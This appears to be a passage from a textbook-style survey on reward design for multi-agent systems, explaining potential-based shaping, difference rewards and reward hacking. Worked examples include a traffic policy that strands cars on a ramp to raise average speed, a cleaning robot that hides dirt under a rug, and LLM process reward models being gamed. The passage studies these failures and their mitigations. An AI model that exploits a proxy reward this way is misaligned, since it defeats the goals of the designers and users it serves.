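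If people choose in this way, the learned reward can equal the value plus a constant. The proof compares two clips that start in the same state, s₀, and last for one move:

1. One clip ends in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The reward for s₀ is in both, so it cancels, and people's preference depends on V(s₁) − V(s₁′).
2. The program explains the same preference by r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′), so its fit is best when these two differences are equal.
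3. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, r̂ and V must differ by the same constant everywhere.

In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, a program that learns this reward will prefer endless driving whenever M is above about 1.01.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, one-move clips, and people who know the value of each state under the best policy, apart from random errors of a particular form. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, because they contain more of the actual reward. Their theorem about mixtures covers only the three-state example, and they think their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. In 2024, Bradley Knox and colleagues showed that the optimal policy stays the same if people instead judge how much worse each action is than the best one available, and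 the program learns this exactly. They also found that agents did poorly when the program learned it only approximately.

Experiments also provide some evidence of the problem. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. Nobody had written a reward for the ladder, so the learned reward probably reflected people's expectation that the agent would go on to reach the key.

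Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for increasingly longer periods. A program rewarded each time a patient briefly resists might never make the exercises harder, because a cured patient would leave and bring it no further reward.

### Potential-based shaping

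Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to make learning faster. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designers give each state s a potential Φ(s), which is their guess at how promising the state is. When the agent goes from s to s′, they add this bonus to its reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. The agent usually receives a positive bonus for reaching a more promising state, but loses that bonus if it goes back.

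Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a short proof based on a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its bonuses is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, which leaves:

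total with shaping = original total − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy cannot change the starting state, so shaping lowers the total of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of the policies stays the same, even if the potentials are badly wrong. (In an endless task, the potentials must be bounded and γ below 1, so that the last term shrinks to nothing.)

A circuit of the lagoon shows how the bonuses cancel. Suppose points A, B and C have potentials of 10, 20 and 30, and γ = 0.9. The table compares potential-based shaping with a fixed bonus for each target and with a plain difference in potential that omits γ:

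| Move | Fixed bonus | Plain difference | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A to B | +10 | +10 | +8 |
| B to C | +10 | +10 | +7 |
| C to A | +10 | −20 | −21 |
| Discounted total for one circuit | +27.1 | +2.8 | −2.71 |
| Discounted total for waiting at A for three steps | 0 | 0 | −2.71 |

With potential-based bonuses, the boat gains no more from circling than from waiting. If γ were 1, both totals would be zero. The plain difference, which omits γ, still favours circling, because the gains come before the loss and discounting makes the loss count for less. The firefighting coordinator's reward, a change in an MOE, also omitted γ.

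If the task ends after T steps, one more term, γᵀΦ(s_T), is left over, and it depends on where the agent finished. Suppose the potential is the percentage of the course completed, and the game ends if the boat sinks. A boat that sinks at 90 per cent would keep much of its bonus, so the reward might favour a reckless run. Giving every final state a potential of zero fixes this. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this is the only restriction on the potential in tasks of finite length, and the designers may revise the potential during training.

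Among bonuses that depend only on the states before and after a step, only potential-based ones are safe in every environment. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves this with a choice between two routes. For example, if going directly from state 1 to state 3 earns 2 and going through state 2 earns nothing, a bonus of 4 for entering state 2 makes the detour better. A potential-based bonus would add the same total to both routes, since they start and end in the same states. The proof shows only that any other bonus goes wrong in some environment, so a fixed bonus may still be harmless on a course where the boat can hit each target only once.

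### Value as a potential

In Q-learning, a common algorithm, an agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on this algorithm as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience then corrects. A bad potential makes a single agent slower to learn but does not change which policy is best.

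The ideal potential is the value V itself, although designers rarely know it, since finding it is most of what the agent has to learn. V is also what made the learned reward in the three-state example so harmful. The following averages come from the formulas for the van, with M = 100, ε = 0.01, no discounting, and V set to zero in the common state:

| Reward the agent receives | Average for endless driving | Average for full trips |
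|---|---:|---:|
| True reward | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| V used as the reward | 97.06 | 1.92 |
| True reward, with V as the potential | −1.00 | 0.97 |

Using V as a potential rewards the van only for changes in V, whereas using V as the reward would reward the van again for every step it spends near a delivery. The potential also makes the right choice immediately clear, because a van that goes on to deliver gets 0.97 for that step, while one that keeps driving gets −1. Without the potential, both get −1 and the benefit of delivering appears only at the next step.

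### Several agents and several equilibria

The guarantee also holds for many agents, even if each has its own potential. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents keep their policies, shaping subtracts the constant Φᵢ(s₀) from agent i's total reward, whatever it does, so its best reply stays the same. Lu and colleagues prove the same result by a different method.

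Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents in a short game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives both agents 9, and a risky route. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions, and both receive 10 if the actions match or −10 if they don't. The game has two kinds of equilibrium: taking the safe route, and taking the risky route with matching actions.

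Each version ran 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents settled on matching in 72 per cent of runs. When the potential was highest for a match, they settled on matching in every run. When it was highest for a mismatch, they never settled on matching and took the safe route instead. This potential probably led them to mismatch so often at first that the first agent learned to avoid the risk, but it could not make mismatching an equilibrium. Another group of agents received fixed bonuses that were not potential-based, including 30 for a mismatch, and learned to mismatch despite the loss of 10.

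In a system of systems, shaping can therefore help when the members might otherwise settle for an inferior arrangement, like the two depots that both use crates when pallets would be better. Shaping can also push the members into an inferior arrangement, whereas in a single-agent problem a poor potential usually only slows learning.

### Potential-based difference rewards

Difference rewards address the question of which agent caused a result, and potentials help with the question of which step did. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined them in two ways:

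- DRiP adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward, which gives Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- CaP adds a potential to the team reward, and uses the system's score without agent i as that potential. This gives G + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ).

In separate experiments, agents learned up to 23.8 times faster with DRiP than with difference rewards alone, and reached results up to 196 per cent better.

The first experiment was a version of the bar problem on a beach with five sections. Each of 100 agents began on one of two sections and could stay or move to a neighbouring one. A section's value peaked at seven visitors, so the best arrangement has seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. The potential gave each agent 10 points for being on its assigned section, and the researchers had assigned agents in exactly these numbers, so the potential contained the solution. The speed-up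 of 23.8 therefore measures how quickly agents can learn an answer that the designers already know, which is much less impressive than the same speed-up on an unsolved problem.

Other potentials helped less. One that attracted agents to slightly overcrowded sections led to worse final results. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover how fast agents learn or which equilibrium they find. Even with this potential, agents using DRiP eventually did as well as agents using the team reward with the best potential tested for it.

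In the second experiment, four agents explored a grid of 100 by 100 squares with a point of interest near each corner. One point, chosen at random for each run, was worth five times as much as each of the others, and only the best observation of each point counted. The agents started near the centre, and the potential was their distance from it. This sent them in roughly the right direction but did not identify the valuable point. They scored almost three times as much as agents with difference rewards alone, a gain of 196 per cent. Difference rewards were a weak baseline here, since even agents rewarded only for their own observations did better, but DRiP beat those agents too.

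CaP needs no hand-written potential, and it improved on the plain team reward in both versions of the beach problem and on a smaller grid. It also avoids a problem from the air traffic section, where a depot lost credit for clearing its yard because the difference reward cancelled tomorrow's benefit. With CaP, the potentials cancel one another over time, leaving the full team reward, including tomorrow's 5 points. Devlin and colleagues point out that difference rewards necessarily change the equilibria in some problems, because the term they subtract is not potential-based. They recommend CaP where a guarantee of unchanged equilibria matters and DRiP where performance matters more.

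### Progress rewards from language models

Designers now also use language models to write rewards for intermediate steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that the rewards it generates are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and that a bonus repeated at every step can teach an agent to delay finishing a task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) says that two earlier systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, also lack this guarantee. It instead has the language model score states from 0 to 1 and uses the score as a potential, so a wrong score cannot change which policy is best.

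Rewarding the steps of a language model's work can cause the same problem. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a program to decide when a language model should take steps such as checking or revising an answer. Rewarding the program for each check could encourage unnecessary checks, so the experiments reward only the quality of the finished task.

Some designers use a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, identifies summing these scores as a primary cause of reward hacking with such models. One remedy is to use the lowest of the remaining scores instead of their sum. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 2.0, and five more easy steps at 0.9 would raise it to 6.5. The minimum would stay at 0.2, so the extra steps would bring no benefit.

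### Errors in the original reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That is fair if the original reward was for finishing the race, but the agent in OpenAI's experiment was rewarded only for the game's score. If OpenAI had added potential-based shaping for progress along the course to that score, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy. The designers would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing before adding the shaping.

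OpenAI suggested other ways to find a better reward, such as learning from human players or asking people to evaluate episodes. Demonstrations would probably have worked here, since almost everyone tries to finish the race. Evaluations might have worked too, but if people gave credit to a boat that looked likely to finish, a program could learn to reward that appearance rather than finishing.

The parcel company from the first section would have the same problem. If its original reward is average delivery time, a well-chosen potential will only help the dispatch programs learn sooner to turn the farms away.

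## Automated cars at a motorway merge: a system measure that misstates the goal

Nobody had designed the boat's video game score to measure racing. Average speed is a more reasonable measure of traffic, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys, but an agent may still learn to raise it in a way that makes journeys longer.

### Holding cars on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) includes an example set on a simulated motorway with an entry ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy controlled the other cars. It observed the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and chose each automated car's acceleration.

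The goal was short journeys without hard acceleration, but the reward used the cars' average speed instead of journey time. Policies with small neural networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the motorway cars far outnumbered the stopped cars and no longer had to make room for them, but it left the automated cars' passengers stuck on the ramp.

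An invented example with ten cars shows how the two measures can diverge. Nine cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, and each has 1,200 metres to go. The speeds are for the first 50 seconds, while all ten cars are still on the road.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car waits nine minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed of the nine motorway cars | 20 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
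| Average speed | 20 m/s | 21.6 m/s |
| Journey time of each motorway car | 60 s | 50 s |
| Journey time of the ramp car | 60 s | 600 s |
| Average journey time | 60 s | 105 s |

A car that stops lowers the sum of the speeds by at most 20 metres per second, but it can increase the sum of the journey times without limit.

At these speeds, holding one car raises the average only if there are more than five motorway cars for each car on the ramp. With four, the average would fall from 20 to 19.2 metres per second. A trial with five or fewer motorway cars per ramp car could therefore miss the flaw.

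Average journey time is also an imperfect measure. The held car loses 540 seconds and each motorway car saves 10, so if more than 54 motorway cars passed during the wait, holding the car would improve the average, even though the driver on the ramp would probably still object.

Better credit assignment would not help, because the reward already matches the system measure G. Without the ramp car, the other nine cars would average 24 metres per second, so the ramp car's difference reward is 20 − 24 = −4 for merging and 21.6 − 24 = −2.4 for waiting. The ramp car would learn to wait, probably sooner than with a noisier reward.

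### Nine proxies in four environments

The merge was one of nine cases in which Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes on a proxy reward and scored them on the true reward, which the policies never received. The cases covered traffic, a simulated COVID outbreak, the treatment of a simulated patient with diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river.

| Environment | Error in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
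|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | No | – |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | – |
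| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Some of these proxies include the right quantities but weight them wrongly. Others measure the wrong thing, as average speed does, or measure the right thing in only part of the system. Partial measurement is a particular danger in a system of systems because the centre may have data from only some of the members. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its motorways can improve its figures by pushing queues onto local streets.

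The count of five failures depends on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the diabetes case, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units. A later study of the same simulator, discussed below, made health the true reward and cost the proxy. Both choices are defensible, and a policy could fail under one and succeed under the other.

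The COVID failure is also debatable. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because restrictions are unpopular when the public sees few signs of infection.

### Capability thresholds

Pan and colleagues mainly varied capability through the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried three other ways of making an agent more capable:

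- Longer training. In Riverraid, the proxy and the true reward first rose together, then the true reward fell as the proxy kept rising.
- Finer control. When a traffic policy could choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- Better information. More COVID testing slightly lowered the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy.

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In the merge case, it dropped at the size where the automated cars switched from merging to stopping. A designer who tested a few small networks and extended the trend would not have predicted the drop.

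A weak relationship between proxy and goal doesn't explain most of the failures. The researchers compared the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy, both very early in training and when its proxy score was highest. The correlation was usually lower in the trained policy but still strongly positive. It was negative only for the merge with average speed as the proxy.

### Spotting a bad policy without the true reward

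In real traffic, the true reward may be available only occasionally or not at all. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could identify bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, which people had checked and found acceptable. At regular intervals during a run, the program measured the difference between the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situation. It judged the policy being tested by either the average or the range of these differences over the run.

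Each percentage below is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Merge, average speed | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Merge, speed near the merge only | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
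| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

(These figures use one measure of the difference between probabilities, the Hellinger distance. Averages based on another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, were the same or worse.)

No detector worked on every task, and someone who didn't know the true reward would not know which to use. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because one of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. The detectors may have performed poorly because they compared actions instead of results. Two policies can produce similar accelerations most of the time and still leave a car in very different places.

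### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might hope to avoid all this by finding a proxy that is safe to optimise however capable the agent becomes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which:

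J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. The two columns of the ten-car example are enough to show that average speed is hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it scores some unequal outcomes the same but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

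The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so with probability 0.5. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. This makes it a linear function of those counts. If two linear functions do not rise in exactly the same direction, some change in the counts raises one and lowers the other. A learner that can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, can make that change. The only unhackable proxies are therefore those that rank every policy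 exactly as the true reward does, and trivial ones that give every policy the same score. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

The theory is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, since an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one condition of this theorem, which should require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a straight line. With two policies, for example, any non-trivial proxy ranks one above the other, so it either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents that train in an imperfect model of their environment, but the result for finite lists has no counterpart there. This is discouraging for systems of systems,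 because designers often have to train agents in models of them.

When a traffic authority tests average speed as a measure on today's roads, it compares only a few ways of driving out of a continuous range, so even a good result cannot show that the measure is unhackable. But a hackable measure may never cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a measure counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if training would never lead from one to the other. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

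### A correlation that holds today

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to how people choose measures in practice. Designers usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. A proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if, over the states and actions that occur under the base policy:

r = average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃) / σ_R̃] × [(R − mean of R) / σ_R], with r > 0

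Here σ is a standard deviation, and the means and standard deviations also come from the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

The merge fits this definition. Under a base policy that imitates human drivers, higher average speed was correlated with shorter journeys. After the policy was trained on average speed, the correlation no longer held, and journeys became far longer than under the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so such stops had almost no influence on the original correlation.

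The 2022 study found a negative correlation for the same proxy. It compared totals over whole runs of its own learned policies, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. A measure can therefore pass one reasonable validation test and fail another.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. A trained policy that improves on today's driving does not count as reward hacking, even if a much better policy exists. The paper also proves, under its own assumptions, that its method of correcting a proxy reward with feedback produces a reward that is not hackable under this definition.

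### How far a correlation can be trusted

The second definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then, for any new policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's:

χ² = Σ (new share)² / (base share) − 1

The sum runs over all combinations of state and action, and a share is the discounted fraction of time that a policy spends in one of them. The bound follows in three steps:

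1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward.
2. Under the new policy, the average proxy is therefore r times the average true reward plus √(1 − r²) times the average error.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error is at most √χ². Putting this into step 2 and rearranging gives the bound.

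Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by half a standard deviation. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward rises by at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8, or about 0.18 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.88 standard deviations, so the new policy may be much worse than today's.

χ² grows quickly when a policy seeks out rare situations. If waiting on the ramp takes up 1 per cent of the time today and 10 per cent under the new policy, χ² is about 0.8. If it takes up half the time, χ² is about 24. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the new policy would then have to raise the proxy by more than 1.5 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The bound does not apply at all if the new policy reaches situations that never occur under the base policy.

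A validated measure is therefore good evidence about small changes to today's operation but poor evidence about large ones. An operator can allow for this by tracking how unusual the agent's behaviour has become, as well as whether its score has risen.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The bound also suggests a remedy: subtract from the proxy a penalty that grows with √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in several environments, including three adapted from the 2022 study. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and diabetes in thousands. Higher is better.

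| Training | Traffic | COVID | Diabetes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a penalty for unusual states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic, training on the proxy alone gave a result 25 times as bad as human-like driving. Training on the same proxy with a penalty for unusual states and actions produced a policy better than human-like driving, with about 84 per cent of the improvement possible with the true reward. The figure was 86 per cent for diabetes but only 11 per cent for COVID, where the proxy leaves out political cost. The penalty prevented a disaster in the COVID case, but it could not supply the missing information about political cost.

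Penalising unusual actions alone, which is common practice in training language models, barely helped with COVID or diabetes. Each slightly low insulin dose looks normal, but a long series of them takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

The designers need an acceptable base policy and a suitable strength for the penalty. The researchers chose the strength for each entry in the table using the true reward, which real designers may not be able to measure. The results therefore show how the method can perform when it is well tuned. To tune it, an operator would need at least some direct measurements of journey times.

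### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown apart from its correlation with the proxy. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward with that correlation. For a given policy, the worst possible true gain is:

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

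In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.36, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.18. The small improvement comes from calculating the worst case exactly.

Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier experiments. To estimate χ², a second network learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. In the earlier code, this network's error in traffic stayed at about 1.4, the value its formula gives for pure guessing. When they trained the network for longer in their own method, the error fell below 0.2. Longer training also made the earlier method less likely to visit situations absent from the base policy. The good traffic result in the table may therefore be due less to an accurate penalty than the theory implies.

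The new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison favours it somewhat, because it trains on that quantity. The researchers also left out runs that reached situations the base policy never visits, and reported separately how often these occurred. As a more independent test, they scored the policies on 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations. On the traffic and COVID tasks, the new method had the highest average and the lowest variation over a wide range of correlations.

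The method requires a base policy and a value for r, and there is no established way to choose r. The researchers tried several values and chose r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for diabetes because these gave the best worst-case results. A variant also requires a list of everything the true reward might depend on, such as speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. The variant did worse when the list omitted something that the true reward included, and the traffic proxy had omitted journey time.

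### Forbidding known exploits

Once designers have seen cars waiting on the ramp, they could penalise the waiting. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested this kind of remedy on a simulated robot in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, as intended, or cover it with a rug.

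The penalty applies each time the robot covers dirt and if it is still carrying dirt at the end. These are the only ways to satisfy the sensor without finishing the job, so in every episode:

rise in the sensor's count = dirt delivered + number of penalties

If the designers stop the robot from incurring more than K penalties, the dirt delivered is at least the rise in the count minus K. This guarantee holds in every episode, whereas the correlation bounds concern averages.

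In the experiment, the robot trained on the sensor alone covered two squares and delivered nothing. A second robot, trained with a penalty of 2 points per exploit, covered none and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. Both ended with a sensor reading of 23. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch of training data, so the penalty was not the only difference between the two. The experiment used one fixed room and did not test the strict limit on penalties.

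The designers must know every exploit in advance, which is realistic in a room with six actions but much harder on a motorway. If they forbid cars to stop on the ramp, a car could creep forward at walking pace. If they set a minimum speed, a car might slow down just before the merge and miss every gap. A rule against a known exploit is still useful, but the equation provides no guarantee against exploits missing from the list.

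### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another method gives less weight to rewards that seem unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) judges reliability by how much several value networks disagree about an action and how much several annotators disagree about its reward. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents in small grid environments. The annotators in the experiments were simulated.

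This method does not need a base policy or a list of exploits, but it assumes that the error in a reward is small wherever the networks and the annotators agree. Average speed at the merge probably breaks this assumption. Annotators who report average speed from accurate sensors would agree, and the networks would also agree after seeing enough cars wait on the ramp. The reward would then count in full even though it measures the wrong thing. The method might work if the annotators judged the journeys instead of reporting average speed, because some annotators would object to the waiting car.

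### Does greater capability make it worse?

The 2022 results are often read as evidence that more capable agents hack more. They do show that this can happen, and the later traffic experiments confirmed that training on average speed alone leads to very long journeys. But in four of the nine cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward. In the Riverraid case with a penalty for shooting, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and usually scored more points. (A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start, where it could survive without playing.)

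Pan and colleagues acknowledge that parameter count is also an imperfect measure of capability. Their trusted policy for the merge with average speed had only one hidden layer of four units, so the thresholds they found have little bearing on where a modern system would change its behaviour.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the outcome is catastrophic if the proxy contains too little information about what the designers want. An outcome is catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold, which is set no higher than what an agent with no knowledge could achieve.

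One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get even one accepted, so it could do little harm. A highly capable agent could get its changes accepted and might find an extreme way to improve its score.

The same theory implies that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes, so more capability can help up to a point and then do harm. The Riverraid agents followed this pattern when they trained for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The theory assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the agent optimises it perfectly. The first assumption fails if an operator measures journey times, notices the queue on the ramp and changes the reward before the harm is done.

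## Teams of language models: learned rewards for each component

In most of the earlier cases, people wrote the rewards themselves or derived them from a formula for the whole system. In systems built from several language models, some designers train another model to supply the rewards.

A question-answering system shows why designers might want to learn a reward for each component. One language model rewrites the question, another picks out search terms, and a search program fetches passages. A third model turns the passages into hints, and a fourth writes the answer. The designers can score the answer, but they have no formula for how much a search term contributed to it.

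Many of these components can work alone. Some are commercial models that their makers also sell to other customers and can change or withdraw for their own reasons. These models come close to passing Maier's two tests, but their makers have no stake in the system's answers. The system's designers choose the prompts and settings, and can reward each component as they like.

### Optimas

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each component its own learned reward. The components have different kinds of settings, such as prompt wording, the weights of a small model, the choice of model and the number of passages to fetch. With a local reward, designers can tune each component by whatever method suits it, without running the whole system for every trial.

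The local reward rₖ takes the input xₖ and the output yₖ of component k and returns a number. It is aligned if, for any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ that the component could give for the same input:

rₖ(xₖ, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(xₖ, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

R is the final answer's score, which is the system measure G. E is the average over the random variation in the later components.

This reward is close to the aligned reward of the bar problem, which was calculated with the other agents' actions fixed. Here only the settings of the later components are fixed, so their outputs still respond to whatever component k gives them. This kind of reward would therefore not have gone wrong in the case of the leaders whose followers copied them.

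The training data are pairs of outputs. To make a pair, the method does the following:

1. It runs the system as far as component k.
2. It draws two different outputs from the component.
3. It runs the rest of the system from each output, several times if necessary, and averages the final scores.
4. It labels the output with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻.

The local reward then learns to minimise the ranking loss:

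Lₖ = −average of log σ(rₖ(xₖ, y⁺) − rₖ(xₖ, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the reward scores the better output 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 2.13 if it scores the better one 2 points lower.

Wu and colleagues prove that a reward which minimises this loss satisfies the alignment condition, assuming the labels contain random errors of a particular form. The best rₖ is a positive multiple of E[R | yₖ], the expected final score given the component's output. It is therefore a value used as a reward, as described in the boat race section. Using a value as a reward was disastrous for the delivery van because the van could collect the value of being near a delivery at every step. A component in these systems acts once per question, so it can collect this value only once.

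### Tuning one component at a time

At each step, Optimas picks a component at random and looks for settings with a higher local reward. It compares a few candidate wordings for a prompt, and uses proximal policy optimization for a small model's weights.

It then runs the whole system on 20 validation questions and keeps the change only if the final score improves. This check protects against errors in the local reward, but it is coarse. If each answer is marked right or wrong, one answer changes the score by five percentage points, so a useless change can pass by luck and a useful one can fail.

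An accepted change can make the other local rewards out of date. Suppose the search program now fetches 25 passages instead of five. A vague search term does less harm, because the right passage is more likely to be among the 25. The hint writer also receives longer inputs than its reward has scored before. Optimas therefore collects a few new pairs after each accepted change and continues training the rewards on new and old pairs together. The microgrids' bands needed the same kind of revision, but the designers had to notice the need themselves. Optimas would not retrain the rewards if the maker of a commercial model updated it unannounced, because only the method's own changes trigger retraining.

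The convergence theorem concerns where this process ends. Let l(v) be the average final score with settings v. Under the theorem's assumptions, the process approaches settings v* for which:

l(v*) ≥ l(vₖ, v*₋ₖ) for every component k and every alternative setting vₖ

Changing a single component then cannot improve the score, but changing two at once still might, as with the depots that both used crates. The validation check rejects the first of those two changes if it lowers the score on its own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee the best overall settings.

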